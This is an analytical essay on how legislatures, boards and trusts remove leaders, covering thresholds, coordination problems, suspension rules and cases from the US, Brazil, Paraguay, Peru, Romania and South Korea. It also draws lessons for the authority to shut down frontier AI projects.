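# Removing popular and powerful leaders, and what it teaches about the power to shut down frontier AI projects

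## What a removal power is and how popularity weakens it

A removal power is a rule that lets a named body end a leader's tenure before the leader's term expires or the leader chooses to leave. Most organisations that give one person a lot of authority have such a rule. Legislatures can impeach presidents and vote out prime ministers, boards can dismiss chief executives, and in some companies a trust can replace the directors.

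Bodies with a clear legal right to dismiss a leader have used it and then had to take the leader back. In June 2012 the governing board of the University of Virginia forced its president, Teresa Sullivan, to resign less than two years into the job. The AAUP, the professional association of American university teachers, objected that the board had not told her or the faculty the specific grounds. After two weeks of protest on campus, all 15 board members voted to reinstate her, according to the Washington Examiner's *U.Va. reinstates ousted president after outcry* (2012). The board's legal powers had not changed in the meantime. OpenAI's board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within days.

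Romania's parliament had a similar experience with President Traian Băsescu in 2007, though its legal position was weaker. Voters had the final say on removal, and World Politics Review's *The Romanian Referendum Battle* calls the suspension a move "of questionable legality". Parliament voted 322 to 108 to suspend him and the Constitutional Court upheld the suspension, but 74 percent of voters rejected his removal in a referendum and he returned to office (JURIST, *Romania president reinstated after referendum*, 2007).

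The difference between formal and effective authority helps to describe what went wrong in these cases. Formal authority is what the written rules let a body do. Effective authority is the ability to make decisions that others obey and that still stand weeks later. Virginia's board had the formal authority to remove its president both on 10 June, when it announced her departure, and on 26 June, when it gave up, but it never had the effective authority to do so.

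In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, the economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) draw a similar line between the right to decide and "real" authority, or effective control over decisions, but they explain the gap by information. A superior who knows too little about the options approves whatever a better-informed subordinate proposes, for fear of choosing something worse. Subordinates also gain real authority when the superior is overloaded or the decision is urgent. A board that learns about its company mainly from the chief executive has this problem long before anyone calls a vote. Obedience is a separate matter, better captured by an older definition from Herbert Simon that the paper quotes. Under that definition, a boss has authority over a worker only as far as the worker accepts it, within some "area of acceptance". Virginia's professors would presumably have accepted a new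 budget from the same board, but they did not accept its removal of the president.

### The four kinds of removal power

Presidents ordinarily serve a guaranteed fixed term and have a popular mandate separate from the legislature's, as Abebe (2022) notes in *Removal of Presidents*. Constitutions therefore make their removal exceptional, usually through impeachment, a formal accusation followed by a judgment. Some also allow removal for incapacity or recall on political grounds. Prime ministers have no guaranteed term and govern only while parliament tolerates them. A few countries, including Germany, make removal harder by requiring a constructive vote of no confidence, in which parliament can remove a head of government only by electing a named successor at the same time.

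In a company, the shareholders elect the board, and the board hires and fires the chief executive. Founders often protect themselves with supervoting shares, which give them more voting power than their economic stake. If a founder owns 10 percent of a company in ten-vote shares and everyone else holds one-vote shares, the founder casts 100 of every 190 votes, or about 53 percent. Other companies instead create a mission guardian, a trustee or director who can put the company's stated mission above its investors' wishes. Investors may insist on an override clause, which lets another group, such as a supermajority of stockholders, cancel the guardians' powers.

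| Kind | Who decides | On what grounds | By what vote | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impeachment | The legislature accuses; a second chamber, a court or the voters judge | Usually serious misconduct or a breach of the constitution | Varies; the US needs a majority of the House to accuse and two-thirds of the Senate to convict | A deputy takes over, or the country holds an early election |
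| Vote of no confidence | Parliament, usually its lower house | None needed beyond lost political support | Usually a majority | The government resigns or seeks an election; under the constructive version the successor takes office |
| Shareholder or board ouster | Directors dismiss the chief executive; shareholders replace directors | Usually none for a chief executive; sometimes cause for a director | A majority of directors, or of shareholder votes | The board appoints an interim or permanent successor |
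| Trust | Trustees with the right to choose some or all directors | The mission or purposes in the trust's founding documents | Whatever those documents require | The trustees change the board, and the new board decides whether the chief executive stays |

Real systems mix these kinds. In Romania, parliament impeaches the president, but the country's voters decide whether to remove him. In all four kinds, the body that votes also depends on others who have no vote: a successor willing to serve, staff who follow the successor's instructions, and courts and funders that deal with the new leader instead of the old one.

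### Why removal is a coordination problem

Few people who take part in removing a leader can do it alone. A director or senator who tries and fails will probably lose a seat, a job or a party's nomination as a result. So each of them has to guess what the others will do.

Suppose a member gains *g* from joining a successful removal, loses *c* from joining a failed one, and gets nothing either way from staying out. If the member thinks the attempt will succeed with probability *p*, joining makes sense only when *p·g* exceeds (1 − *p*)·*c*, which means that *p* must exceed *c*/(*c* + *g*). When *c* is three times *g*, the member needs to be more than 75 percent sure of success, so even someone who firmly believes the leader should go may not join.

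Suppose a board of seven needs four votes to remove a leader. Anna will vote for removal whatever happens. Ben will join if he expects one other vote, Carla if she expects two, and David if he expects three. The other three directors are loyal to the leader. Anna's vote brings in Ben, their two votes bring in Carla, and those three bring in David, so the leader is removed. Now suppose the staff first publish a petition supporting the leader, which makes Ben a little more nervous, and he will join only if he expects two other votes. Anna's vote is no longer enough to bring him in, so Carla and David don't join either, even though the petition hasn't changed their views. The four could still remove the leader if each were certain of the other three, but they will no longer join one after another.

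Political scientists have used the same idea to explain why rulers obey constitutions. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, models the policing of a ruler as a coordination problem among citizens. In the model, two groups watch a sovereign who may violate the rights of one, both or neither. A group loses something by challenging the sovereign, and a challenge works only if both groups join it. The groups can protect themselves by coming to each other's aid, because each expects that if it doesn't help now, it will face the sovereign alone later. But the groups' positions differ, and Weingast argues that they will struggle to overcome this without some central means of coordination.

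James Fearon extended this to a large population. In the working-paper version, Fearon (2006), a ruler divides a sum *v* among the citizens in each period and keeps the rest. Protesting costs each citizen *c*, and the ruler falls if at least *k* of them protest. It is always possible that nobody protests, because nobody expects anyone else to, and the ruler keeps everything. But a better outcome is also possible, in which citizens would all protest if the ruler shortchanged any one of them, because they believe that if they let it pass, nobody will ever protest again.

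Two conditions have to hold for this to work. First, the ruler must prefer keeping what is left over every period to taking *v* once and losing office. This caps the citizens' total share at δ*v*, where δ (between 0 and 1) measures how much everyone values the next period relative to this one. Second, each citizen's share *x* must be worth defending, which means δ*x*/(1 − δ) must be at least *c*, the cost of protesting. With δ at 0.9, a citizen who receives 1 per period will bear a protest cost of up to 9. The good and bad outcomes differ only in what people expect of each other. A removal rule also depends on these expectations, so it can lapse even when most of those entitled to use it dislike the leader.

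Private discontent does not shift those expectations. Fearon shows that if citizens see only their own treatment, and protests below a certain size stay invisible to everyone else, no peaceful arrangement gets the citizens anything from the ruler. They need a signal that everybody sees and knows that everybody else sees. In the published version, *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Fearon 2011), the electoral calendar and known rules provide one. If a ruler cancels an election, everyone learns of it at once and can react together. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast 2014) describes a wider literature that treats law itself as a focal point, an announcement that helps people settle on one of several possible outcomes. A well-drafted removal power can work the same way. When the rules fix who votes, when, and how many votes suffice, doubters know when to act and bystanders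 know whose decision to follow.

Visible support for the leader is also a public signal, and it works against the removal. It can reach the voting members before the vote, as the petition reached Ben, or it can reach everyone else afterwards. At Virginia, the board had already acted when the support became visible. The University of Virginia's *Sullivan Reinstated, and Attention Turns To Challenges Ahead* reports that some faculty members resigned and that most professors, students, alumni and administrators supported Sullivan. The Washington Examiner reported that the interim president said he would wait for the board's next vote before he went on negotiating his own appointment. By then, a dean or donor who was inclined to accept the change had good reason to think it would not last, and each person who held back for that reason made it less likely to last. When the board reversed itself,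 more than 1,000 people were standing outside, and the rector who had led the board through the affair seconded the motion to reinstate Sullivan.

So the mechanism that lets citizens restrain a ruler can also let a leader's supporters defeat the body meant to restrain the leader. The models do not guarantee that people will coordinate to defend the rules.

### Popularity, pivotal groups and entrenchment

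Whether a leader is removed depends less on general popularity, as measured by polls, than on support in the pivotal group. These are the people whose consent settles the matter, such as the last senators needed for a two-thirds vote or the staff a company cannot run without. A president whom most of the country dislikes is safe from conviction in a 100-seat senate if 34 senators stay loyal. Comparative studies of impeachment treat this legislative shield, meaning enough loyal legislators to keep a removal vote below its threshold, as one of the best protections a president can have.

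Fearon's model gives a reason why leaders might concentrate on such groups. A ruler who needs the support of only a few organised groups to stay in office, say the army and the large landowners, can leave everyone else with nothing. The fewer people it takes to depose the ruler, the more each of them can get. With *v* at 100 and δ at 0.9, ten citizens who all count can get at most 9 each, while three who can depose the ruler on their own can get 30 each.

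Băsescu's second referendum shows how much the two kinds of support can differ. In July 2012 parliament impeached him again, by 256 votes to 114. About 89 percent of those who voted wanted him out, but he stayed because turnout was about 46 percent and the law required 50, as JURIST reported in *Romania presidential referendum fails for lack of minimum voter turnout* (2012). He had urged people to boycott the vote. In 2007 he had needed and won a majority of voters, but in 2012 the turnout rule made the people who stayed at home pivotal, even though some of them may have been indifferent to him.

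Entrenchment, by contrast, is legal control of votes, appointments or money. A founder with supervoting shares is entrenched even if every employee wants a change, whereas Sullivan was popular but not entrenched. Drafters of a removal power can counter entrenchment by changing the rules, such as by limiting a founder's votes or letting outsiders appoint directors. Changing the rules doesn't make a leader less popular, so removing a popular one means preparing the pivotal group with a stated reason, evidence, and a successor people will follow. A leader who is both popular and entrenched is the hardest to remove, and the two reinforce each other, since a popular founder is in a good position to demand special shares.

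The same question applies to companies that build frontier AI, the most capable models of the day, but there the target is a project rather than a person. Shutdown authority is the power to order a stop to a model's training, deployment or internal use, and to have people carry out the order. When a leader is removed, the organisation keeps running under someone else, so most of the staff can comply and still continue their work. To comply with a shutdown, they must give up that work and not resume it, even while copies of the model exist and competitors carry on.

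### Which cases reach a vote

Famous removal fights are a selected sample of how removal powers work, because leaders who expect to lose often leave first. The British prime minister Keir Starmer announced his resignation on 22 June 2026, before any leadership contest had opened, saying he had heard Labour MPs' answer on whether he should lead them into the next election (Xinhua, *British PM Starmer announces resignation*, 2026). Three days earlier his rival Andy Burnham had won a seat in parliament, which he needed to be able to challenge Starmer. Burnham then looked set to take over without a contest (The Express Tribune, *UK PM Keir Starmer announces resignation*, 2026). A list of no-confidence votes would leave out this episode, although the threat of removal evidently worked.

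A hypothetical example shows how much the record of votes can mislead. Suppose 20 leaders face a serious challenge. Fifteen see that they lack the votes and resign, while the other five fight and three of them survive. Challengers lose three of the five recorded votes, even though 17 of the 20 leaders are gone. Threats that work even earlier, as when a chief executive drops a plan because the board would not accept it, leave almost no trace.

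The list is also biased in the other direction, because it leaves out leaders so secure that nobody bothers to challenge them. Their absence makes removal powers look stronger than they are. Nobody knows the net effect of these biases, so success rates computed from contested votes deserve little trust. The contested cases are better evidence of how removals break down, such as who refused to go along, how soon they refused, and what the removing body had failed to prepare.

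## Choosing the grounds and the vote threshold for impeachment

An impeachment clause specifies which failings justify removing a president and how many legislators must agree. The grounds can be narrow, such as treason, bribery and other serious crimes, or broad enough to include governing badly. The threshold can be a simple majority or a supermajority, usually two-thirds. One party often controls a simple majority but rarely a supermajority.

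### Misconduct or political failure

A 1787 draft of the US constitution allowed impeachment only for treason and bribery. George Mason of Virginia feared that Congress would be unable to remove a president who leaned toward tyranny without committing either crime, so he proposed adding "maladministration". James Madison objected that such a vague word would let the Senate remove a president whenever it wanted. Mason then proposed "other high crimes and misdemeanors" instead, and the convention accepted it.

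Madison's objection is still the main argument for narrow grounds. If a legislature can end a president's fixed term over bad government, it can overrule the voters whenever it dislikes their choice, and the president has reason to avoid necessary but unpopular decisions. Narrow grounds also require accusers to prove something definite, which gives the president's allies a respectable reason to change sides.

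The argument for broad grounds is that a president can lose the ability to govern without committing a crime. If there is no legal way to remove such a president, opponents may stretch the criminal law or act outside the law. In Honduras, until 2013, only the Supreme Court could remove a president, and only after a criminal conviction. In 2009 President Manuel Zelaya planned a vote on replacing the constitution, and most of Congress turned against him, including much of his own party. Soldiers seized him at home and flew him to Costa Rica. Congress declared the presidency vacant the same day, and the Organization of American States later suspended Honduras. In 2013 Honduras gave Congress an impeachment power that covers "manifest negligence, inability, or incompetence". Nobody can know whether the army would have stayed out of it if Congress had held that power in 2009.

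In 2021 the constitutional scholars Tom Ginsburg, Aziz Huq and David Landau published what they describe as the first comprehensive comparison of how countries remove presidents. They distinguish a "bad actor" model, in which impeachment is meant to remove criminals, from a "political reset" model, in which it ends a crisis after a president has lost public support and any working majority. They also counted the grounds for removal in every constitution that in 2017 had a procedure for removing the head of state.

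| Ground for removal | All 149 constitutions | 68 presidential and semi-presidential democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes | 59% | 63% |
| Violating the constitution | 46% | 28% |
| Incapacity | 37% | 28% |
| Treason | 34% | 28% |
| General dissatisfaction | 13% | 10% |
| Other | 19% | 15% |

Many constitutions list several grounds, so the columns add up to more than 100 percent. Few openly allow removal for general dissatisfaction, but those that do define the grounds broadly. Ghana's constitution covers conduct that brings the presidency into "disrepute, ridicule or contempt", and Paraguay's covers poor performance in office. Brazil's names offences against "probity in administration" and the budget law, which gives legislators wide discretion.

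Ginsburg, Huq and Landau favour broad grounds for impeaching presidents and narrow ones for judges, who need protection from the politicians they rule against. They would pair the broad grounds with a demanding supermajority and a quick new election. They want the election because a vice president who would inherit the office has a motive to plot, and they cite credible rumours of plotting by the vice presidents who took over in Paraguay in 2012 and Brazil in 2016. Of the 69 presidential and semi-presidential constitutions that say what follows a removal, 51 provide for a quick new election.

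### Ten removals since 1990

Legislators often propose impeachment but rarely complete it. Ginsburg, Huq and Landau found at least 210 proposals against 128 heads of state in 61 countries between 1990 and 2018. Parliaments passed only 22 impeachment votes in that period, and only ten directly elected presidents lost office through impeachment.

Most of those removals looked more like the end of a political crisis than the punishment of a crime. Typically, the president was already unpopular, the opposition controlled the legislature, and some of the president's own side defected. Many of the offences were minor. Impeachment therefore worked roughly like a no-confidence vote in a parliamentary system, but with a higher vote threshold and a legal charge. *La parlamentarización del juicio político en América Latina entre 1990 y 2022* (García Marín 2023) reaches a similar view of Latin America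 and calls the trend the "parliamentarisation" of impeachment.

To see whether removal damaged democracy, Ginsburg, Huq and Landau used the Polity index, which rates countries from −10 (full autocracy) to +10 (full democracy). They compared each country's scores two years before and two years after the removal. Six of the ten scores did not change. Venezuela's fell by one point after 1993 and Madagascar's by two after 1996, while Paraguay's rose by one after 2012 and Peru's by eight after 2000. All ten countries scored at least 6, the usual cut-off for a democracy, after the removal. Failed impeachment votes did little harm either. Of at least 20, only one preceded a steep fall, in the Central African Republic in 2002.

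The average change across the ten removals is +0.6 on a 21-point scale, but without Peru it is −0.2, which is close to zero. Alberto Fujimori's removal in Peru was part of the collapse of an authoritarian government, which probably explains the jump there better than the vote does.

Ten cases are too few to rule out a serious danger. If each removal carried a one-in-five chance of ending a democracy, there would still be about an 11 percent chance of seeing no collapse in ten cases. The paper warns against reading the figures as cause and effect, because the rules shape how presidents behave and when legislators dare to act. Nobody can observe what would have happened if those presidents had stayed. Polity also measures institutions rather than public trust, and a two-year window is short. Brazil's unchanged score after 2016 was measured before Jair Bolsonaro, the right-wing populist who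 won the 2018 election, took office. The list of removals stops in 2017, just before Peru began losing presidents faster than any other country in the data had.

The figures support the modest claim that lawful removal has not generally wrecked democracies. Ginsburg, Huq and Landau go further and tentatively suggest that the world has too few impeachments. That depends on a judgement about the presidents who stayed in office, which the data don't include.

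### How the threshold decides who must defect

The political scientist Young Hun Kim studied impeachment attempts in new democracies from 1974 to 2003. Impeachment required a supermajority of three-fifths or more in about 66 percent of the country-years in Kim's sample, a simple majority in 24 percent, and less than a majority in the other 10 percent.

The same threshold, such as two-thirds, can make removal easy in one legislature and practically impossible in another, depending on how the parties divide the seats. Suppose a chamber has *N* seats and removal needs *T* votes. The president survives if at least *N* − *T* + 1 members, the legislative shield, refuse to vote for removal. If the president's opponents hold *O* seats, they need *T* − *O* defectors from the president's side. When that number is zero or less, the opposition can remove the president without any defectors, and the impeachment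 clause works as an ordinary no-confidence vote. When it is very large, no plausible offence will produce enough defectors.

The political scientist Aníbal Pérez-Liñán developed the idea of the shield from Latin American cases. *Building a Legislative Shield* (Pérez-Liñán 2007) argues that a partisan Congress may protect a president even when there are important reasons to investigate, as in Colombia. Legislators may also press charges without real proof or public demand, as in Panama in 1955 and the United States in 1998. *A Two-Level Theory of Presidential Instability* (Pérez-Liñán 2014), a later study of 116 Latin American presidents over 28 years, found that strong support in Congress could neutralise popular protest. The data only hinted that loyal crowds can also protect a president from a hostile Congress.

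Kim found that scandal and protest against the president made impeachment attempts more likely, and that presidents were better able to fend them off when their own party held a larger share of seats. The combined seats of the president's coalition had no significant effect, which Kim suggests is because coalitions are less cohesive than parties. A drafter who assumes that coalition partners will vote against impeachment may therefore be overestimating the president's support.

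The United States has two disciplined parties, so it is easy to count how many votes conviction needs from the president's party. Conviction takes 67 votes when all 100 senators vote. In February 2020 the Senate tried Donald Trump for abuse of power and obstruction of Congress, after he had pressed Ukraine to investigate a political rival. Democrats and their allies held 47 seats and needed 20 of the 53 Republicans. Only Mitt Romney joined them, and only on abuse of power, so 48 senators voted to convict on that charge and 47 on obstruction. In February 2021 the Senate tried Trump for inciting the attack on the Capitol. Democrats and their allies now held 50 seats and needed 17 Republicans. Seven joined them, which left the vote to convict at 57, ten short. Trump had already left office by then, and he won the presidency again in 2024.

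Under a simple majority rule, the Senate would have convicted Trump in 2021 but not in 2020. Under a three-fifths rule, it would have acquitted him both times. These are rough guesses, because senators vote with the threshold in mind. Some of the seven Republicans who voted to convict in 2021 might have hesitated if their votes had been decisive, and others might have joined them if conviction had been within reach.

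Trump's approval rating in Gallup's polls fell from 49 percent just before the verdict in his first impeachment trial to 34 percent in January 2021, shortly before his second. Among Republicans, it fell only from 94 percent to a little over 80. Most Republican senators depend on those voters for their next nomination, so his support among them stayed high enough to protect him from conviction.

### Coalition allies and the offence

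The Brazilian Chamber of Deputies elected in 2014 voted on cases against two presidents, each requiring the votes of 342 of its 513 deputies to proceed. In April 2016, 367 deputies voted to impeach Dilma Rousseff, 25 more than necessary. The Senate then removed her with 61 of 81 votes, seven more than the 54 required. Michel Temer, her vice president and successor, faced two criminal charges in 2017 that could proceed only with the chamber's consent. His opponents got 227 votes in August and 233 in October, more than 100 short each time.

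The evidence against the two presidents doesn't explain the difference. The petitioners accused Rousseff of breaking budget law by temporarily moving money from state banks to social programmes, as earlier governments had done. Prosecutors accused Temer of corruption, and later of organised crime and obstructing justice. In a poll, 81 percent of Brazilians supported his removal, more than had supported hers.

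A comparison of Rousseff, Temer, Fernando Lugo of Paraguay and Pedro Pablo Kuczynski of Peru in the *Journal of Latin American Studies* explains their different outcomes by how they treated their coalition partners. All four led minority parties and faced a credible threat of impeachment. According to the study, scandals, protests and crises put impeachment on the agenda, but allies decide the outcome based on whether the president still protects their interests.

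Rousseff depended on the PMDB, a large centre-right party that also supplied her vice president. One of its leaders, Eduardo Cunha, was speaker of the lower house and decided which impeachment petitions went forward. He had rejected more than ten. Prosecutors investigating bribery at the state oil company, Petrobras, were closing in on him, and Rousseff did not shield him. In late 2015 an ethics committee, in which three deputies from Rousseff's party held the decisive votes, decided to investigate Cunha. Hours later he accepted the petition on the budget charge, which he had called insufficient eight months earlier. The PMDB left the government in March 2016. In the April vote, 61 percent of the legislators who had joined her coalition after her re-election supported impeachment.

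Temer was more careful with his allies, many of whom were under investigation too. Before the first vote, his side replaced hostile members of the committee that reviewed the charge, and he directed local spending to supportive deputies. Afterwards the PMDB suspended six dissenting deputies from party functions and took influential posts away from dissenters.

Lugo, a former bishop, won Paraguay's presidency in 2008 with the help of the centre-right Liberal Party. Kim gives Lugo's own alliance only two of the 80 seats in the lower house and the Liberals 26. With all 80 members present, impeachment needed 54 votes, and Lugo's opponents had at most 52, so he was safe as long as the Liberals stayed. But he excluded his Liberal vice president, Federico Franco, from choosing cabinet ministers and would not back a Liberal as his successor. In June 2012 a clash over land left 17 people dead. Lugo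 responded by putting a politician from the rival Colorado Party in charge of the police, and ignored the Liberals' demand to withdraw the appointment. The lower house impeached him by 76 votes to 1, and the Senate removed him the next day by 39 to 4. Franco took over and said the procedure was "the same as the vote of no confidence".

The two comparative studies disagree about Lugo's popularity. Ginsburg, Huq and Landau call him deeply unpopular, which fits their account of impeachment as the end of a crisis, while the *Journal of Latin American Studies* comparison describes him as having broad public support. A poll reported in the Paraguayan press that July found that people still thought better of him than of Franco, but this does not prove that he had broad support. If Lugo was popular, his case shows that legislators can remove a popular president once a single coalition partner leaves.

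| Vote | For removal | Needed | Public opinion | The pivotal group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump, US Senate, 2020 (abuse of power) | 48 of 100 | 67 | 49% approved | 1 of 53 Republican senators voted to convict |
| Trump, US Senate, 2021 | 57 of 100 | 67 | 34% approved | 7 of 50 Republican senators voted to convict |
| Lugo, lower house, 2012 | 76 of 80 | 54 | Disputed | The Liberals deserted him |
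| Rousseff, lower house, 2016 | 367 of 513 | 342 | 62% disapproved in early 2015 | 61% of her coalition's legislators voted to impeach |
| Temer, lower house, August 2017 | 227 of 513 | 342 | 81% wanted him removed | Only a handful of his party's deputies rebelled |
| Kuczynski, Congress, December 2017 | 78 of 130 | 87 | Low approval | Ten opposition members abstained |

Temer survived with worse numbers than Trump had in either trial, and the pivotal group's behaviour matches the outcome in every row. That match is partly true by definition, because the pivotal group is the one whose votes decide the outcome. It is more informative that the conflicts with allies were visible months or years before the votes. The comparison covers only four presidents, chosen because impeachment was already a serious threat, so it gives little evidence of how often badly treated allies do nothing.

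### Peru as a test of lower thresholds

Peru has removed more presidents in recent years than any comparable democracy, which is a reason for caution about lowering the threshold in response to Trump's acquittals. Its constitution lets Congress declare the presidency vacant for "permanent moral incapacity", a phrase that legislators can apply to almost anything. It also limits the charges that anyone can bring against a sitting president, as Yaya (2026) explains in *¿Qué pasa si denuncian a la presidenta del Perú?*, so most complaints about a president become arguments for a vacancy.

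But the threshold for a vacancy is two-thirds, the same fraction as in the US Senate. Until July 2026 Peru had a single chamber of 130 members, so removal took 87 votes. In December 2017 the vote to remove Kuczynski fell nine short. Kenji Fujimori and nine other members of the main opposition party abstained, and three days later Kuczynski pardoned Kenji's father, former president Alberto Fujimori. Kuczynski resigned in March 2018, before a second vote, after videos showed his lawyer offering public spending in return for votes.

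Congress then removed Martín Vizcarra in November 2020 with 105 votes and Pedro Castillo in December 2022 with 101, hours after Castillo had tried to dissolve it. In October 2025 it removed Dina Boluarte by 122 votes to 0, according to JURIST's *Peru Congress removes President Boluarte from office on moral incapacity grounds*. All three votes would have met even a three-quarters threshold, which would have required 98 votes. Peruvian presidents tend to have few or no loyal legislators, so their opponents rarely need defectors. Kuczynski's party held 14 percent of the seats, and Vizcarra had no party in Congress.

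A lower threshold would have mattered in two cases. Under a simple majority, Congress would have removed Kuczynski on its first vote, in 2017. It removed José Jerí, who followed Boluarte, by a different route. Jerí was president of the country only because he was president of Congress, so when legislators censured him in that role in February 2026, by 75 votes to 24, he lost both offices (JURIST, *Peru Congress removes interim president over corruption allegations*, 2026). A vacancy vote would have needed 12 more votes in favor.

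In 1997, Ecuador's Congress lacked the two-thirds it needed to impeach President Abdalá Bucaram, so it declared him mentally incapacitated by 44 votes to 34, which took only a simple majority. Ecuador had seven presidents in the next ten years. When there are several ways to reach the same result, the one with the lowest threshold sets the real standard. Kim found that most countries with an incapacity clause make it at least as hard to use as impeachment. Ecuador and Chile are the exceptions.

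*Peru's political fragility laid bare as another leader falls to congressional vote* (IntelliNews, 2026) reports that Peruvian legislators had filed 28 vacancy or censure motions against presidents since 2016. It counts three as successful, which seems to leave out the one against Jerí. Congress chose the legislator José María Balcázar to replace Jerí, making him the country's eighth president in a decade (Associated Press, *José María Balcázar becomes Peru's eighth president in a decade*, 2026). Keiko Fujimori, who won the 2026 election, has since succeeded Balcázar.

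A supermajority requirement does little to restrain removal when the legislators who vote also gain from the vacancy. Peru's vice presidents had often resigned or already become president, so the head of Congress was next in line. Manuel Merino held that post when he led the removal of Vizcarra, and he then became president. Jerí also became president from that post when Congress removed Boluarte. Legislators also had little public reputation to lose. The outgoing Congress finished its term with under 5 percent approval (Bianchi 2026, *El legado del Congreso saliente*). Fujimori's party voted to remove Castillo and Boluarte but opposed removing Jerí (Yaya 2026, *Keiko Fujimori ignora las vacancias que apoyó el fujimorismo*).

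Merino's presidency also shows the limit of a large majority. Vizcarra was popular, and many Peruvians saw his removal as cover for corrupt legislators. Although the 105 votes to remove him were well above the threshold, mass protests forced Merino to resign in less than a week. Vizcarra did not return to office, but Congress lost the president who had replaced him. Boluarte's removal, by contrast, has held, and hardly anyone in Congress or on the streets wanted her back. In June 2026 a court refused to suspend her removal while she challenges it (Yaya, 2026, *Poder Judicial rechaza intento de Dina Boluarte de suspender su vacancia*).

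In October 2026, César Holguín, a member of the new lower house, proposed that a presidential vacancy should also end the terms of all 60 senators and 130 deputies and force a general election within six months, as Palomino (2026) reports in *César Holguín propone que en caso de vacancia presidencial también se cierre*. Ginsburg, Huq and Landau had discussed the same idea. They thought it would make legislators consider the consequences of removing a president, but could also deter deserved impeachments.

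Holguín's bill has a more practical weakness. It would apply only when the vacancy is based on a serious and manifest failure in running the government. Legislators who wanted to keep their seats could instead accuse the president of corruption, or of anything else that counts as moral incapacity. The rule would discourage removal for political failure, where a fresh election is most needed, and leave removal on other grounds as easy as before. A mandatory election after every vacancy would close that gap, but it would also protect some corrupt presidents.

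Peru's record is therefore weak evidence against a threshold such as three-fifths in a country with two large parties. It is better evidence that a threshold cannot make up for a vaguely defined offence, an easier alternative route to removal, and legislators who stand to take over the presidency.

### Signs that a design is failing

One warning sign is that the argument shifts from what the president did to whether it counts as an offence. In 1868 members of the US House wanted to impeach Andrew Johnson for obstructing the enforcement of federal laws, but most of the case concerned a statute that limited his power to dismiss officials. The Senate voted 35 to 19 to convict him, one vote short of the required two-thirds. In 1998 the House rejected a charge of abuse of power against Bill Clinton by 285 votes to 148 and impeached him for perjury and obstruction of justice instead. Much of the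 trial was then about whether lying about an affair was serious enough to justify removing him. In 2020 Donald Trump's lawyers argued that abuse of power broke no established law. In 2021 many Republican senators argued that the Senate could not try someone who had left office. Their leader, Mitch McConnell, called Trump "practically and morally responsible" for the attack on the Capitol but voted to acquit him because he was no longer president.

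Some argument over definitions is healthy, since a president's term deserves legal protection. But if legislators read the clause differently depending on which party holds the presidency, the wording gives them a way to avoid judging the facts, and tightening the wording will probably just move the argument to another word.

The other sign is voting along party lines. In Trump's first trial, 99 of 100 senators voted with their party on abuse of power, and 93 did in his second trial. When nearly every legislator votes this way, evidence can change few votes, and legislators start to use the procedure for display. By 2020 members of Congress had filed impeachment resolutions against every president since Richard Nixon except Jimmy Carter. Sponsors could take credit with their supporters and run almost no risk that the president would be removed.

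A legislature can remove a leader with votes from across party lines and still spend little time on the facts. Boluarte lost by 122 to 0 after what her lawyer said was 50 minutes' notice, and Lugo had two hours to present his defence to the Senate.

Both problems are smaller when someone other than the legislators establishes what happened. In South Africa an ombudsman, the Public Protector, reported that President Jacob Zuma had spent public money on his private home, and the Constitutional Court ruled that the findings were binding. Zuma's party kept supporting him for a while, but it could no longer dismiss the findings as opinion, and he resigned in 2018. South Korea goes further and gives its Constitutional Court the final decision on removal, as it did with Park Geun-hye in 2017 and Yoon Suk Yeol in 2025.

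## Suspending the leader while a court decides

South Korea's arrangement leaves weeks or months between the legislature's accusation and the court's judgment, and somebody has to govern in the meantime. Gouverneur Morris, a delegate to the convention that wrote the US constitution, saw problems both with suspending the president during that time and with leaving him in power. According to Madison's notes in the *Records of the Federal Convention*, Morris asked in July 1787 whether impeachment would suspend the president. If it did not, "the mischief will go on". If it did, it would be "nearly equivalent to a displacement", and the president would depend on those with the power to impeach him.

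Eight weeks later, Morris and John Rutledge moved to suspend impeached officers until they were tried and acquitted. According to the debate text published by Teaching American History, Madison objected that one house could then vote a temporary removal at any moment to make way for someone "more favorable to their views". The motion failed with three states in favor and eight against, according to the National Park Service's *September 14, 1787*.

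An impeached US president keeps every power unless the Senate convicts. The House impeached Trump over the Capitol attack on 13 January 2021, and he remained commander in chief for the last week of his term. The nearest American equivalent to suspension is the Twenty-fifth Amendment, which lets the vice president and a majority of the cabinet declare a president unable to serve. But it depends on the president's own team to act, and Vice President Mike Pence had refused to use it the day before the impeachment.

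### How suspension rules differ

| Country | What suspends the president | Who then decides | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Nothing | The Senate, by two-thirds | None |
| Brazil | The Senate opens a trial | The Senate, by two-thirds | Suspension lapses after 180 days |
| South Korea | Two-thirds of the National Assembly vote to impeach | The Constitutional Court, with at least six votes | 180 days, but only advisory |
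| Romania | A majority of parliament votes to suspend | The voters, in a referendum | 30 days to hold the referendum |

Tanzania suspends a president even earlier, when two-thirds of its legislature vote to set up an inquiry. Abebe warns that a legislature can abuse suspension to sideline a president on a weak case, and advises using it only late in the process and after a supermajority vote. A milder rule takes away only the powers a president could use to defeat the process. An impeached president in Zambia may not dissolve the legislature, and a Turkish president under investigation may not call elections. Abebe suggests that such restrictions could also cover appointments, pardons and states of emergency.

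What happens when the time limit expires matters as much as its length. When Brazil's limit expires, the president returns to office while the trial continues, so the president's allies gain from delay. In South Korea the suspension lasts until the court rules, so delay helps those who prefer the acting president. Rousseff's trial ended on the 111th day of her suspension, well within Brazil's limit. But Temer replaced her cabinet on his first day as acting president, which is close to the displacement Morris described.

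Countries also differ in when they bring in judges. In The Gambia, a tribunal first decides whether the president is guilty, and then the legislature votes. Abebe notes that this gives hesitant legislators a ruling to rely on, but also lets them keep a guilty president in office. South Korea puts the court last, so legislators cannot overrule it, but the court must have enough judges to decide.

### Park's removal in 91 days

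KLRI's *Constitution of the Republic of Korea* (1987), an English translation by a state research institute, allows impeachment only if the president has broken the constitution or another law while performing official duties. A majority of the National Assembly must propose impeachment, and two-thirds of all members, or 200 of 300, must approve it. The president's powers immediately pass to the prime minister. If the court removes the president, the country elects a successor within 60 days.

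Park Geun-hye won the presidency in 2012 with strong support from older voters. In autumn 2016 journalists revealed that a private friend, Choi Soon-sil, had edited her speeches and used their connection to get money out of large companies. Huge weekly protests followed, and Park's approval rating fell to 4 percent in Gallup Korea's polls. On 9 December the Assembly impeached her with 234 votes. The opposition and independents held 172 seats, so at least 62 of the 128 members of her own party voted against her.

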